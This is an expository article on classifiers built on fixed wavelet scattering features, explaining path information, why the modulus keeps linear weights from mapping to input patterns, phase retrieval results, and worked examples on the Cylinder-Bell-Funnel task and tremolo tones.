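# Explaining classifiers built on fixed nonlinear features: path information and input-space explanations

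## A fixed nonlinear transform followed by a linear classifier

A classifier assigns an input, such as a sound recording or a photograph, to one of several classes. In a neural network, training on labelled examples determines both the features computed from the input and the rule that turns those features into a decision. In an older design, training determines only the rule. A fixed feature transform, which is a function that the designer chooses and training does not change, converts each input into a list of numbers. For each class, a linear classifier then multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds the products to get a score.

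When a linear classifier follows a fixed nonlinear transform, its weights are easy to inspect, but they apply to the transformed features, and the person using the classifier usually wants to know about the original sound or picture. How hard it is to relate the features to the input depends on the transform. It is hard for the wavelet scattering transform, even though every filter in it has an explicit formula. *Group Invariant Scattering* (Mallat, 2011) set out the theory of this transform, which repeats two operations, a wavelet filter and an absolute value, and then averages the result.

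### From signal to features

The first step filters a time-varying signal x by convolving it with a wavelet ψ, a short oscillating waveform whose values sum to zero. Convolution slides the waveform along the signal and, at each time t, adds up the products of their overlapping values.

(x ∗ ψ)(t) = ∫ x(u) ψ(t − u) du

The result is large, either positive or negative, where the signal varies at about the rate of the waveform, and close to zero where the signal is flat. One wavelet therefore covers one band of frequencies. To cover the others, the transform uses a family of copies, ψ_λ(t) = λψ(λt), each squeezed or stretched so that its centre frequency is λ. For audio, *Deep Scattering Spectrum* (Andén and Mallat, 2013) uses eight copies per octave. For images, the designer also rotates the wavelet, and λ then stands for both a scale and an orientation.

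The second step takes the modulus, the absolute value of each filtered sample. The transform later averages over time to discard exactly when things happen, but a filtered signal swings above and below zero, so its overall average is zero whatever the original signal was. Bruna and Mallat (2012), in *Invariant Scattering Convolution Networks*, point out that the average stays zero after any linear operation whose output shifts with its input, so something nonlinear has to come between the filter and the average. They also require this operation to commute with small deformations of the signal, preserve its energy and never magnify the difference between two signals. Under a mild smoothness condition, only the modulus meets these requirements, up to a constant phase factor.

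The modulus drops the sign of the filtered signal if the wavelet is real-valued, and the phase if it is complex-valued. This leaves a nonnegative curve that is high when the signal is active in the wavelet's frequency band and low when it is not. With complex wavelets, this curve usually varies more slowly than the filtered signal. Mallat gives the example of two pure tones that fall within the band of a single wavelet. After the modulus, the output oscillates at the difference between their frequencies, which is lower than either.

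The third step averages with a low-pass filter φ, typically a Gaussian bump of duration T. After this step, moving the whole signal by much less than T hardly changes the output. Averaging the signal directly gives the coefficients of order zero, and averaging after one wavelet and one modulus gives those of order one:

S₀x(t) = (x ∗ φ)(t)

S₁x(t, λ₁) = (|x ∗ ψ_λ₁| ∗ φ)(t)

Averaging has a price. It removes everything in the curve |x ∗ ψ_λ₁| that changes faster than T, which in music includes the attack of a note and the wobble of a vibrato. The scattering transform gets some of this back by treating the curve as a new signal. It filters the curve with a second wavelet, takes the modulus again, and only then averages:

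S₂x(t, λ₁, λ₂) = (||x ∗ ψ_λ₁| ∗ ψ_λ₂| ∗ φ)(t)

These are the coefficients of order two. A coefficient's order is the number of wavelets used to compute it. The definition allows third and higher orders, but in practice most people stop at two. Andén and Mallat's measurements on recorded speech suggest when that is reasonable. With an averaging window of 23 milliseconds, the first order holds 94.5% of the signal's energy and the second only 4.8%. With a window of 370 milliseconds, the first order holds 34.9%, the second 53.3% and the third 11.6%. Averaging over a longer window erases more of the signal, which leaves more for higher orders to recover. On handwritten digits, Bruna and Mallat found that adding the second order cut classification errors by about 30%, while adding the third made little difference.

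The last step is subsampling. Neighbouring values of a smoothed curve are nearly equal, so the program keeps only one in every few. Many implementations also subsample after each wavelet. Each choice of filters then produces a short row of numbers, one per output position, and each position corresponds to a rough location in the original signal.

The path of a coefficient is the ordered list of filters that produced it. A first-order coefficient has the path (λ₁) and a second-order coefficient has the path (λ₁, λ₂). The sequence matters, because filtering with ψ_λ₁, taking the modulus and then filtering with ψ_λ₂ gives a different result from applying the two filters in reverse. Weber (2021), in *On Interpreting Sonar Waveforms via the Scattering Transform*, a doctoral thesis that uses the word "layer" for order, points out a difference from convolutional neural networks that makes paths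 possible. Each channel in a convolutional layer adds together filtered versions of many channels from the previous layer, whereas a scattering transform never adds across channels. Each of its filters works on the output of exactly one earlier filter, so the computation branches like a tree and every coefficient has a single path. The tree grows exponentially with the order, which is another reason to keep it shallow.

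### From features to a class

Stacking the coefficients of an input x, over all chosen paths and output positions, gives a feature vector S(x). The classifier that Saito and Weber (2025), in *Explainable and Class-Revealing Signal Feature Extraction via Scattering Transform*, put on top of it is multiclass logistic regression. Each class k has an intercept αₖ and a weight vector βₖ with one entry per coefficient. The score of the class is αₖ + βₖ·S(x), and a function known as the softmax turns the scores of all K classes into probabilities that sum to one:

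pₖ(x) = exp(αₖ + βₖ·S(x)) / Σⱼ exp(αⱼ + βⱼ·S(x)), with j running from 1 to K

The log-ratio of two class probabilities is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, and its sign determines which of the two classes is more probable: log(pₖ/pⱼ) = (αₖ − αⱼ) + (βₖ − βⱼ)·S(x). Coefficients of order one and above are averages of absolute values, so they cannot be negative. A positive weight on one of these coefficients therefore raises the score of its class in proportion to the coefficient, and a negative weight lowers it.

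Training picks the intercepts and weights that give the correct labels of the training examples a high probability. When there are more weights than examples, as is common with scattering features, many different settings fit the training set perfectly, and most of them will do badly on new signals. Saito and Weber address this with the lasso, a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the weights. This penalty pushes a weight towards zero equally strongly however small the weight becomes, so a weight stays nonzero only if it improves the fit faster than it increases the penalty, and many weights end up at exactly zero. The classifier thus selects the features with nonzero weights, which are far fewer than those in the full feature vector.

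Coefficients of different orders often differ by orders of magnitude, which slows the fitting of a linear model or worsens the fit. Before training, Weber therefore rescales each signal's coefficients of a given order by their overall norm. This rescaling affects how weights should be compared across orders.

### Why leave the features fixed

The main attraction is that the transform comes with guarantees. Suppose someone warps a signal slightly in time, replacing x(t) with x(t − τ(t)), where the displacement τ is small compared with the averaging window. Writing x_τ for the warped signal, the features then satisfy, up to second-order terms,

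‖S(x_τ) − S(x)‖ ≤ C · sup|τ′(t)| · ‖x‖

The quantity sup|τ′(t)| measures the most that the warp stretches or compresses the signal at any point. It is zero for a pure shift, and a 1% stretch changes the features by at most an amount proportional to 1%. In Andén and Mallat's numerical experiments with Morlet wavelets (complex waves under a Gaussian bump), the constant C was about twice the largest number of wavelets per octave, so finer frequency resolution makes the features less stable.

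The absolute value of the Fourier transform, which records how much of each frequency a signal contains, does not change under shifts but can change a lot under small stretches. A stretch by a small fraction ε moves a component at frequency ω by εω. At high frequencies that is enough to move a narrow peak completely off its old position, so two versions of what a listener would call the same sound end up with features that are far apart. The scattering transform avoids this problem because it uses wavelets, whose bands widen as frequency rises. It is also stable to noise, since the distance between the features of two signals never exceeds the distance between the signals.

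A network that learns its filters has to pick up this kind of tolerance from examples, so fixed features should help most when examples are scarce. The early evidence agreed. On the MNIST handwritten digits, Bruna and Mallat compared scattering features with a convolutional network of the time. With 300 training images the scattering classifier made 4.7% errors and the network 7.18%. With 5,000 images the figures were 1.03% and 1.52%, and by 10,000 the network had edged ahead. (The classifier in that comparison fitted a separate low-dimensional model to each class, so it was a close relative of the linear pipeline and not the same thing.)

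More recently, Zhang, von Seeger and colleagues (2026), in *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks*, tested several scattering-based models, each with a single linear layer on top, on four image collections that include textures, materials and satellite views. One model kept the scattering transform fixed, and another started from the same transform but adjusted its filters during training. When training data were extremely limited, the adjustable model beat both the fixed one and the same architecture started from random filters. So a fixed transform is somewhat less accurate than one whose filters can adjust slightly, even with very little data, which is the setting that suits a fixed transform best.

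The fixed transform still has the advantage of not depending on the training set. Fichera, Ivkovic and colleagues (2026) rely on this in *Bayesian Scattering*, which proposes scattering features with a simple probabilistic model on top as a baseline for estimating uncertainty on images. In its simplest form, that model is a Bayesian version of linear or logistic regression. Because the features are not fitted to the training images, they cannot overfit them, which matters when the test images come from another hospital or another country. Fichera and colleagues do not present the method as state of the art, and methods of this kind seem a reasonable choice where data are few and the mathematics is useful, but a poor one where the only aim is the highest possible accuracy.

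### The Cylinder-Bell-Funnel task

Saito and Weber try out their ideas on a small synthetic problem, which Saito helped to introduce in 1995 and which has since become a common test for methods that classify time series. Every signal has 128 samples and consists of a single noisy pulse. The class depends on the shape of the pulse:

- Cylinder: (6 + η) · χ(i) + ε(i)
- Bell: (6 + η) · χ(i) · (i − a)/(b − a) + ε(i)
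- Funnel: (6 + η) · χ(i) · (b − i)/(b − a) + ε(i)

Here i counts the samples from 1 to 128, and χ(i) equals 1 when i lies between a and b and 0 elsewhere. The start a is a random integer from 16 to 32, and the length b − a is a random integer from 32 to 96. The height varies with η, which is drawn once per signal from the standard normal distribution, while the noise ε(i) is drawn from the same distribution separately at every sample. Without the noise, a cylinder jumps up, stays level and drops; a bell climbs steadily from zero and then drops; and a funnel jumps up and then slopes down to zero.

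For both sets of filters, Saito and Weber use the "Mexican hat" wavelet, the second derivative of a Gaussian, which is real-valued and looks like a central peak with a dip on either side. The first set has 14 filters and the second has 11, which makes 154 second-order paths. They reduce the number of samples by a factor of 1.5 after each wavelet and by a factor of 8 after the final average, which leaves 7 of the original 128 samples (128/1.5/1.5/8, rounded down). They keep only the second-order coefficients, so each signal yields 7 × 14 × 11 = 1,078 features.

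The classifier fits three weight vectors, with 3,234 weights in total, to only 300 training signals (100 per class), so it needs the lasso. It classified about 99% of 3,000 new signals correctly.

Weber's thesis reports more results on the same task, including a harder version. In the classic task, the pulse always starts near the beginning of the signal, so a classifier can do well by checking whether particular samples are high or low. To prevent this in the harder version, Weber shifted each signal circularly by a random amount, so that samples pushed off one end reappeared at the other. Weber then trained the same kind of classifier, logistic regression with the lasso, on five different sets of features. Accuracies are percentages on 3,000 test signals.

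| Features | Classic, 100 signals per class | Shifted, 100 signals per class | Classic, ten examples | Shifted, ten examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw samples | 94.7 | 47.1 | 87.7 | 40.3 |
| Absolute value of the Fourier transform | 57.1 | 59.2 | 33.5 | 56.8 |
| Scattering, first derivative of a Gaussian | 99.5 | 55.6 | 96.9 | 56.0 |
| Scattering, first derivative then second | 99.7 | 51.8 | 95.5 | 52.9 |
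| Scattering, second derivative (Mexican hat) | 99.83 | 71.2 | 94.2 | 47.3 |

These figures are from Weber's results table. The text of the thesis has slightly different figures for raw samples, 93.6% on the classic task and 51.8% on the shifted one. Weber does not explain the discrepancy, but it does not affect any of the comparisons below.

The classic task is easy. Classifying the raw samples already gives 94.7% accuracy, all three scattering models exceed 99%, and the best result Weber could find on a public leaderboard for methods trained on 30 examples was 99.81%. The task is convenient for studying explanations because the classifier works and we already know what the right answer looks like.

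On the shifted task, the accuracy of the linear classifier on raw samples falls to 47.1%, where guessing would give 33%, because each weight applies to a fixed moment and the pulse no longer occurs at a fixed time. The best scattering model also falls, from 99.83% to 71.2%. Its averaging protects it only from small shifts, and a shift of half the signal moves the response from one of the seven output positions to another. Complete shift invariance would not be enough for high accuracy either. The absolute value of the Fourier transform is completely shift-invariant and scores about the same on both versions of the task, but that score is below 60%.

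Most of the remaining mistakes on the shifted task are confusions between bells and funnels. Out of 1,000 test signals in each class, the Mexican-hat model identified 968 cylinders correctly, but it labelled 393 bells as funnels and 376 funnels as bells. This is probably because a funnel is a bell reversed in time. The Mexican hat is symmetric, so reversing a signal reverses the order of the output positions along each path but otherwise leaves the coefficients largely unchanged. Random shifts then scramble that order, which leaves a linear classifier very little information to separate the two classes.

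With only ten training examples, scattering still clearly beats raw samples on the classic task, with 96.9% for the best variant against 87.7%. But on the shifted task, no scattering model beats the Fourier features, and the Mexican-hat model, which led with 100 signals per class, is the worst of the three scattering models.

These accuracies don't show what in the signals the classifier responds to, which is the question that matters to Saito and Weber. Their interest comes from sonar, where they had used the same combination of scattering features and a simple classifier to recognise objects underwater. If they knew which part of an echo identified an object, they might be able to design transmitted pulses or sensors around it. The lasso selects a few coefficients and gives each a weight. About what any of those coefficients means in the original time domain, they write, "the only explicitly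 available information is the so-called path information", the indices of the wavelet filters that produced it. In the Cylinder-Bell-Funnel classifier, each coefficient is identified by one pair of filters out of 154 and one of seven positions along the signal.

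## Why the learned weights have no single counterpart in the input

The absolute value prevents us from translating a weight on one of those 1,078 coefficients into a single shape in the signal. If the features were linear, a weight of 3 would correspond exactly to the shape that the coefficient measures, multiplied by 3.

### When the features are linear

Suppose that the transform multiplies the input x, written as a column of samples, by a fixed matrix A. The features are z = Ax, and each row of A is one filter at one position. The score is then

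w·z = w·(Ax) = (Aᵀw)·x

where Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns swapped. The vector Aᵀw adds up the filters, each multiplied by its weight. It has one entry per input sample, so a user can plot it as a waveform or an image, and the score measures how well the input lines up with that one pattern. This holds for every input. To compare classes k and j, the user puts βₖ − βⱼ in place of w.

A wavelet transform without the modulus is linear in this sense. Weber points out that the most efficient way to raise a wavelet coefficient is to add a copy of the wavelet at the coefficient's position, whatever the signal already contains. Averaging and subsampling are linear too. If the filters overlap, their contributions to Aᵀw add up.

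The simplest linear case is Weber's classifier on the raw samples of the Cylinder-Bell-Funnel signals. There A changes nothing, so the weights are already a pattern in the input. The cylinder's weights favour moderate activity throughout the middle of the signal, while the bell's weights count against activity near the start, around sample 35. The intercepts alone give an all-zero signal a 94% probability of being a bell, so the bell's weights mostly show which activity makes a bell less likely.

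### What the modulus changes

A classifier might take an input with two samples and use a single feature, z = |x₁ − x₂|, with weight 3. The filter (1, −1) sums to zero, so it is a very short wavelet.

| Input (x₁, x₂) | x₁ − x₂ | Feature z | Score 3z | Local pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 2 | 2 | 6 | (3, −3) |
| (0, 2) | −2 | 2 | 6 | (−3, 3) |
| (7, 5) | 2 | 2 | 6 | (3, −3) |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | none |

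The local pattern is the set of weights on the samples themselves that reproduces the score for nearby inputs. Near (2, 0), the first sample is larger, so the score is 3x₁ − 3x₂ and increasing x₁ raises it. Near (0, 2), the score is 3x₂ − 3x₁ and increasing x₁ lowers it. The average of these two patterns is (0, 0), which would suggest that neither sample matters.

No other fixed pattern does better. The input (1, 1) lies halfway between (2, 0) and (0, 2), so a linear score that matched the scores of those two inputs would give (1, 1) the average of those scores, which is 6, but its actual score is 0.

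Changing the weight to −3 makes many inputs tie for the highest score. The score −3|x₁ − x₂| can never exceed 0, and it equals 0 whenever x₁ = x₂, as it does at (0, 0), (1, 1) and (500, 500). No input has a feature value equal to the weight either, because z = |x₁ − x₂| is never negative.

A full scattering transform has all of these problems, and one more that appears only when there are several features.

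### Different inputs share the same features

Turning a signal upside down changes the sign of x ∗ ψ everywhere but leaves |x ∗ ψ| unchanged. Saito and Weber's classifier uses only second-order coefficients, so it gives a funnel and an upside-down funnel the same score. Adding a constant to the signal, as in going from (2, 0) to (7, 5) in the table, also makes no difference, because the wavelet removes the constant. Weber also rescales each signal's coefficients by their norm, which removes the signal's overall size.

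If a complex wavelet responds only to positive frequencies, the modulus of its output is the same constant for a sine and a cosine of the same frequency, even though one is zero where the other peaks.

Averaging then blurs position. When the averaging window is as large as the input, all information about position is lost. Bruna and Mallat show two images that look nothing alike but have the same first-order coefficients at that setting. The second-order coefficients differ because one image has much sparser wavelet responses than the other.

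Sometimes counting features is enough to prove that some different inputs must have the same features. Mallat (2016), in *Understanding Deep Convolutional Networks*, estimates that a scattering transform averaged over a whole image of N × N pixels, with K orientations and two orders, has about (K log₂N)²/2 coefficients. For a 256 × 256 image and eight orientations, this gives 2,048 coefficients for 65,536 pixels. Counting cannot prove the same for the Cylinder-Bell-Funnel classifier, because it has more features than the signal has samples.

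### The effective pattern depends on the input

With real-valued filters, the linear formula survives in a modified form. Let D(x) be the diagonal matrix that holds the sign, +1 or −1, of each entry of Ax. Then

w·|Ax| = (AᵀD(x)w)·x

The pattern is now AᵀD(x)w, and it can change whenever a filtered sample crosses zero. Saito and Weber's first set of 14 filters, applied to 128 samples, produces 1,792 filtered values, each with a sign, and the second set adds more. Each combination of signs that a signal can produce has its own pattern. With complex wavelets, no region has a constant pattern, because the phases change continuously with the signal.

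A user can therefore still trace a single decision back to the signal, for instance with a gradient, but the result for one funnel may not hold for another. Averaging the patterns over many signals may not help, because the signals x and −x always have opposite patterns. Shifting a pure tone by half a period negates it, so in recordings where the timing is arbitrary, the average pattern can be close to zero even for a feature that determines every decision.

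### Negative weights match no signal

Scattering coefficients of order one and above are never negative, so a weight vector with a negative entry cannot be the feature vector of any signal. Comparing class k with class j gives the weights βₖ − βⱼ, and comparing j with k reverses the sign of every entry, so at least one of the two vectors must contain negative entries.

In Weber's scattering classifier for the Cylinder-Bell-Funnel task, the largest weights are all negative. Weber takes this to mean that the classifier mostly recognises each class by ruling out the other two. No signal has features that match these weights, so one can only look for a signal whose features come close in some chosen sense. The result depends on this choice. In the two-sample example with weight −3, every input with x₁ = x₂ comes equally close, and adding a penalty on the size of the input, as Weber does, selects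 (0, 0), which is silence.

### Coefficients move together

Neighbouring wavelets overlap in frequency so that they leave no gaps. The Mexican hat's Fourier transform is zero only at frequency zero, so all of its filters overlap, and a signal that makes one respond makes all of them respond at least slightly. The Gaussian used for averaging is positive everywhere, so each response also spreads, however faintly, to every output position. The lasso, however, produces weight vectors that are mostly zeros. No signal would have features equal to such a vector, even if all its nonzero weights on first-order coefficients were positive.

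Weber measured this coupling on ordinary Morlet wavelet coefficients, with no averaging. A search for the signal with the largest coefficient at 48.2 Hz, relative to the signal's size, returned almost exactly the 48.2 Hz wavelet, as expected. Yet some of that signal's coefficients at 57.4 Hz were larger than those at 48.2 Hz. Weber scales the wavelets to have equal peaks in frequency, which gives the higher-frequency ones more energy. When Weber changed the search to also keep all the other coefficients small, the resulting signal was slightly more concentrated around the target but no longer looked like the wavelet.

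So it may be impossible to change the signal in a way that raises one coefficient and keeps the rest fixed, which is the change a user assumes when reading a weight as the effect of raising that coefficient alone. Rescaling by the norm couples the coefficients further, because their total is then fixed and one can rise only if others fall. Weber leaves out the rescaling when interpreting individual coefficients.

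### What overlapping filters can restore

Overlap also has a benefit, because it can restore much of what the modulus removes. Add two features to the small example, |x₁| and |x₂|. The inputs (2, 0) and (0, 2) still have the same value of |x₁ − x₂|, but the three features together are now (2, 2, 0) for one and (2, 0, 2) for the other. In general,

2x₁x₂ = x₁² + x₂² − (x₁ − x₂)²

so the three magnitudes determine whether x₁ and x₂ have the same sign. The only thing left undetermined is the overall sign: (2, 0) and (−2, 0) still have identical features.

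Recovering a signal from magnitudes in this way is called phase retrieval. For wavelets, the question is whether the curves |x ∗ ψ_λ| for all filters, before any averaging, determine x. Mallat and Waldspurger (2014), in *Phase retrieval for the Cauchy wavelet transform*, first describe a case where these curves do not determine x. Shannon wavelets divide the frequency axis into bands that do not overlap, so each band has to be recovered from its own magnitude alone, which is not enough.

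The answer changes for Cauchy wavelets, which are complex, overlap and respond only to positive frequencies. Mallat and Waldspurger prove that the magnitudes of any two of the filtered signals determine the positive-frequency part of x, up to one phase factor common to all frequencies. The proof treats the filtered signals as values of a single smooth function of a complex variable along different horizontal lines. The magnitude along one line narrows each zero of the function to two mirror-image positions. If two different functions had the same magnitudes on two lines, the mismatch between their zeros would repeat at regular intervals forever, which would require more zeros than functions of this kind can have. In practice two filters are far too few, because frequencies outside their bands barely affect their outputs.

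The leftover phase factor can greatly change the shape of a real signal without changing the magnitudes. It turns the phase of every positive frequency by the same angle and that of every negative frequency by the opposite angle, so the signal stays real. A quarter turn converts a cosine into a sine, and a noiseless cylinder, with its flat top, into a pair of spikes of opposite sign at the two edges. Mallat and Waldspurger regard the missing negative frequencies as unimportant in practice, since in a real signal the positive ones determine them. Alaifari, Bartolucci and Wellershoff (2020), in *Phase retrieval of bandlimited functions for the wavelet transform*, object that this argument is incomplete because of the phase factor.

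Alaifari and colleagues get a stronger result by assuming that the signal is real and band-limited, with no frequencies above some maximum. For a broad class of wavelets, including the Mexican hat, the magnitudes then determine the signal up to its overall sign. At very fine scales, the Mexican hat's response is proportional to the signal's second derivative, so the magnitudes give the absolute value of that derivative. A band-limited function is smooth enough that its absolute value determines it up to overall sign, because crossing zero usually leaves a kink in the absolute value, while only touching zero does not. But the argument needs arbitrarily fine scales, and the filter bank in the Cylinder-Bell-Funnel classifier has only 14 filters.

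Other theorems replace the limit on frequencies with different conditions. Alaifari, Daubechies and colleagues (2016), in *Reconstructing real-valued functions from unsigned coefficients*, prove that real signals that decay exponentially can be recovered up to sign using band-limited filters. Alaifari, Bartolucci and Wellershoff (2023), in *Unique wavelet sign retrieval from samples without bandlimiting*, require only that the signal be real and have finite energy, but they use three wavelets at every scale. These can be a wavelet, its quarter-turned copy and their sum, so the relative signs can be worked out from the magnitudes, as in the small example with three features. In one case this takes 3.75 times as many samples as recovery from coefficients with known signs. Real wavelets are never enough for complex signals, because a signal and its complex conjugate have the same magnitudes.

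The most recent of these results uses the fewest measurements. In *Phase Retrieval of Bandlimited Signals Using a Morlet Wavelet*, Liu, Ning and colleagues (2026) prove that two wavelets, each at one fixed scale, determine a complex band-limited signal up to a global phase, with sampling at twice the usual minimum rate. The first wavelet is a Morlet. The second is built for the purpose and is not a rescaled copy of the first, so the theorem does not carry over directly to a scattering filter bank.

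Even when the wavelet magnitudes determine a signal uniquely, it may not be possible to recover it reliably. Mallat and Waldspurger show that the inverse is continuous but not uniformly continuous, so signals that are far apart can have almost identical magnitudes. For example, if a slow signal f₁ and a fast signal f₂ have frequencies so far apart that no wavelet responds appreciably to both, every wavelet gives nearly the same magnitude for f₁ + f₂ as for f₁ − f₂. The relative sign of f₁ and f₂ is recoverable in principle, but a little noise hides it.

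The same thing can happen around gaps in the wavelet transform, where the response is close to zero. According to *Stable Phase Retrieval in Infinite Dimensions* (2016), recovery from Cauchy wavelets loses stability at only a polynomial rate as the area of such a gap grows. For the Gabor transform, which uses windows of one fixed width, the loss is exponential.

### What the averaging removes

These theorems all start from unaveraged magnitudes, whereas a scattering transform outputs only averages. Bruna and Mallat therefore attribute the loss of information to the averaging, not the modulus. One step of the transform keeps both the signal's low-pass average and the unaveraged magnitudes, and for suitable wavelets it has a continuous inverse. Inverting the whole transform would mean working back from the highest order, but the transform discards the unaveraged magnitudes left over at that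 point. Although they contain little energy, the error from omitting them accumulates with every step back.

Adding more orders reduces the remainder. Waldspurger (2016) explains in *Exponential decay of scattering coefficients* that the modulus moves the energy of a frequency band to a band of about the same width around zero, where the next average can capture it. For suitable wavelets, the coefficients of all orders together contain the signal's entire energy. Waldspurger's theorem requires wavelets that respond more strongly to positive frequencies than to negative ones, so it does not cover real wavelets such as the Mexican hat, which respond equally to both. Even where the theorem applies, different signals can have the same energy, as x and −x do.

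How much information is lost also depends on the signal. Mallat notes that the modulus preserves the distance between two values when one of them is zero, so it loses less information about signals whose wavelet responses are mostly zero. In Mallat's experiments, such an image was reconstructed almost perfectly, except for its position, from far fewer coefficients than it had pixels.

Even if the input could be recovered perfectly from its features, the weights would not have a counterpart in the input. In the small example with three features, the features determine the input up to sign. If the classifier gives |x₁ − x₂| a weight of 3 and the other two features a weight of zero, the local patterns at (2, 0) and (0, 2) are still (3, −3) and (−3, 3). The weight vector (3, 0, 0) has no negative entry, but it is not the feature vector of any input, because x₁ and x₂ would both have to be zero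 and differ by 3.

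## What the path of a scattering coefficient tells a user

A user who knows a scattering coefficient's path knows which property of the signal it measures, although a weight on the coefficient does not correspond to one shape in the signal. With complex wavelets, that property is fairly easy to describe. It is how strong the signal is in some frequency band, or how that strength rises and falls. Coefficients computed with real wavelets, such as the Mexican hat in the Cylinder-Bell-Funnel classifier, are harder to interpret.

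### Reading a path in a sound

A coefficient of order zero has an empty path and is the local average of the signal. In audio it is close to zero, because recordings contain little energy at very low frequencies. In the Cylinder-Bell-Funnel signals it would follow the height of the pulse, but Saito and Weber's classifier does not use it.

A first-order coefficient, with path (λ₁), measures the average strength of the signal in the band around λ₁, near one output position. The complex wavelet picks out the band, and the modulus traces the band's envelope, the smooth curve that runs along the peaks of the oscillation. With eight wavelets per octave, the band around 1,000 Hz is roughly 125 Hz wide. Andén and Mallat average the envelope rather than its square, so that a few large values do not dominate. The coefficients are therefore only approximately the energy in each band, though people often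 describe them that way. They are still close to the mel-frequency spectrogram, a standard set of features in speech recognition.

A second-order coefficient with path (λ₁, λ₂) measures how strongly the envelope of the band around λ₁ fluctuates at the rate λ₂. *Joint Time-Frequency Scattering* (Andén, Lostanlen and Mallat, 2018) calls λ₁ the acoustic frequency and λ₂ the modulation frequency. If λ₁ is 1,000 Hz and λ₂ is 8 Hz, the coefficient is large when the sound near 1,000 Hz gets louder and softer about eight times a second. *Extended playing techniques* (2018), a study of musical instrument recognition, lists tremolo, vibrato and dissonance among the things second-order coefficients capture.

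### A tone with tremolo

Tremolo is a regular wavering in loudness, and a tone with tremolo is simple enough to follow through the whole transform:

x(t) = a(1 + m cos Ωt) cos ωt

Here a is the amplitude, ω sets the pitch, Ω sets the tremolo rate, and m, between 0 and 1, is the tremolo depth. If the pitch is 1,000 Hz and the tremolo rate is 8 Hz, multiplying out the product gives three steady components, at 992, 1,000 and 1,008 Hz, all well within one band.

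Suppose the first wavelet passes all three with the same gain g. Because it responds only to positive frequencies, it turns each cosine into a complex exponential of half the amplitude:

(x ∗ ψ_λ₁)(t) = (ag/2)(1 + m cos Ωt) e^{iωt}

The modulus removes the factor e^{iωt}, and the pitch disappears with it:

|x ∗ ψ_λ₁|(t) = (ag/2)(1 + m cos Ωt)

If the averaging window covers several cycles of the tremolo, the cosine averages out and the first-order coefficient is

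S₁ = ag/2

The second wavelet does the opposite. It removes the constant and keeps the cosine, again at half the amplitude, with a gain h that is largest when λ₂ matches the tremolo rate. The modulus of the result is constant in time, so averaging does not change it:

S₂ = agmh/4

The second-order coefficient therefore grows with both the amplitude a and the depth m. Dividing by the first-order coefficient removes the amplitude:

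S₂/S₁ = mh/2

The table gives the values for a few tones, with both gains set to 1.

| Tone | a | m | S₁ | S₂ | S₂/S₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet, half-depth tremolo | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| Loud, half-depth tremolo | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Quiet, full tremolo | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Loud, no tremolo | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The loud tone with half-depth tremolo and the quiet tone with full tremolo have the same second-order coefficient, 0.25, but different ratios. A classifier that uses only the coefficient cannot tell them apart, and a positive weight on it could mean that sounds in the class are loud near 1,000 Hz or that they have deep tremolo.

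The same tremolo can show up in first-order or second-order coefficients, depending on the length of the averaging window, which the path does not include. One cycle of an 8 Hz tremolo lasts 125 milliseconds. With a 23-millisecond window, the first-order coefficient rises and falls with the tremolo from one output position to the next, and there is no second-order path at 8 Hz because a wavelet that slow does not fit in the window.

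### Dividing by the first-order coefficient

Andén and Mallat use this ratio as a feature in its own right. They divide each second-order coefficient by the first-order coefficient with the same λ₁, after adding a small constant ε to the denominator so that silence does not cause a division by zero. They also show that the result for the tremolo tone holds much more generally. Their model of a sound is an excitation, such as the pulses of the vocal cords, that passes through a resonant cavity and is then multiplied by a slowly varying loudness a(t). As long as the band contains at most one harmonic of the pitch and some appreciable sound,

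S₂/S₁ ≈ (|a ∗ ψ_λ₂| ∗ φ) / (a ∗ φ)

The right-hand side contains neither the pitch nor the resonance. A microphone or room that boosts some bands and weakens others also makes little difference if its gain is roughly constant across each band, because it then multiplies S₁ and S₂ by the same factor.

Six synthetic sounds illustrate this. Three have a pitch of 600 Hz, one with a smooth attack, one with a sharp attack and one with a tremolo. The other three have the same loudness curves but use noise instead of a pitched excitation. At the fourth harmonic, the smooth attack produces large ratios only at low λ₂, the sharp attack also produces them at higher λ₂, and the tremolo produces a peak at its own rate. The noisy versions produce much the same ratios, apart from small random fluctuations.

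Weber's rescaling instead divides the coefficients of each order by their overall norm, so they still change if one band gets louder relative to the others. However, it can remove the depth of a tremolo. If the signal is a single tone with tremolo, every second-order coefficient is proportional to am, so dividing by their norm cancels both a and m and leaves only each path's share of the signal's total modulation.

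Andén and Mallat take logarithms of their features before classification, which gives a linear classifier another way to use the ratio. Because log(S₂/S₁) = log S₂ − log S₁, the classifier can learn to give the logarithms of the two orders equal and opposite weights. It could not get the ratio from the raw coefficients, because no weighted sum of S₁ and S₂ equals S₂/S₁.

### Different sounds on the same path

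Even the ratio does not identify the kind of sound. Take away the tremolo and add a quieter steady tone, 8 Hz higher and a quarter as strong:

x(t) = cos ωt + 0.25 cos (ω + Ω)t

Neither tone changes in loudness. But they drift in and out of step eight times a second, which a listener hears as beating, and the envelope of the band rises and falls accordingly:

|x ∗ ψ_λ₁|(t) = (g/2) √(1 + 0.25² + 0.5 cos Ωt)

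With both gains again set to 1, this gives S₁ = 0.508 and S₂ = 0.062, a ratio of 0.122. A single tone of amplitude 1 with a tremolo of depth 0.25 gives 0.500 and 0.0625, a ratio of 0.125. The beating pair also produces a faint ripple at 16 Hz, about a sixteenth as strong as the one at 8 Hz, but the two sounds are otherwise nearly indistinguishable on these paths.

Andén and Mallat present this as a strength because the second-order coefficients reveal two tones that the first wavelet is too broad to separate, and measure the interval between them. In their example, notes at 600 and 675 Hz sound first together and then one after the other. The first-order coefficients are almost the same in both cases because averaging over 512 milliseconds blurs the order of the notes. On the paths with λ₁ near 600 Hz, the chord produces a large coefficient at λ₂ = 75 Hz, which disappears when the notes do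 not overlap. This difference helps a classifier distinguish chords from sequences. But a user who finds a large weight on the path (600 Hz, 75 Hz) cannot tell from the path whether the class contains two notes or one note whose amplitude varies 75 times a second.

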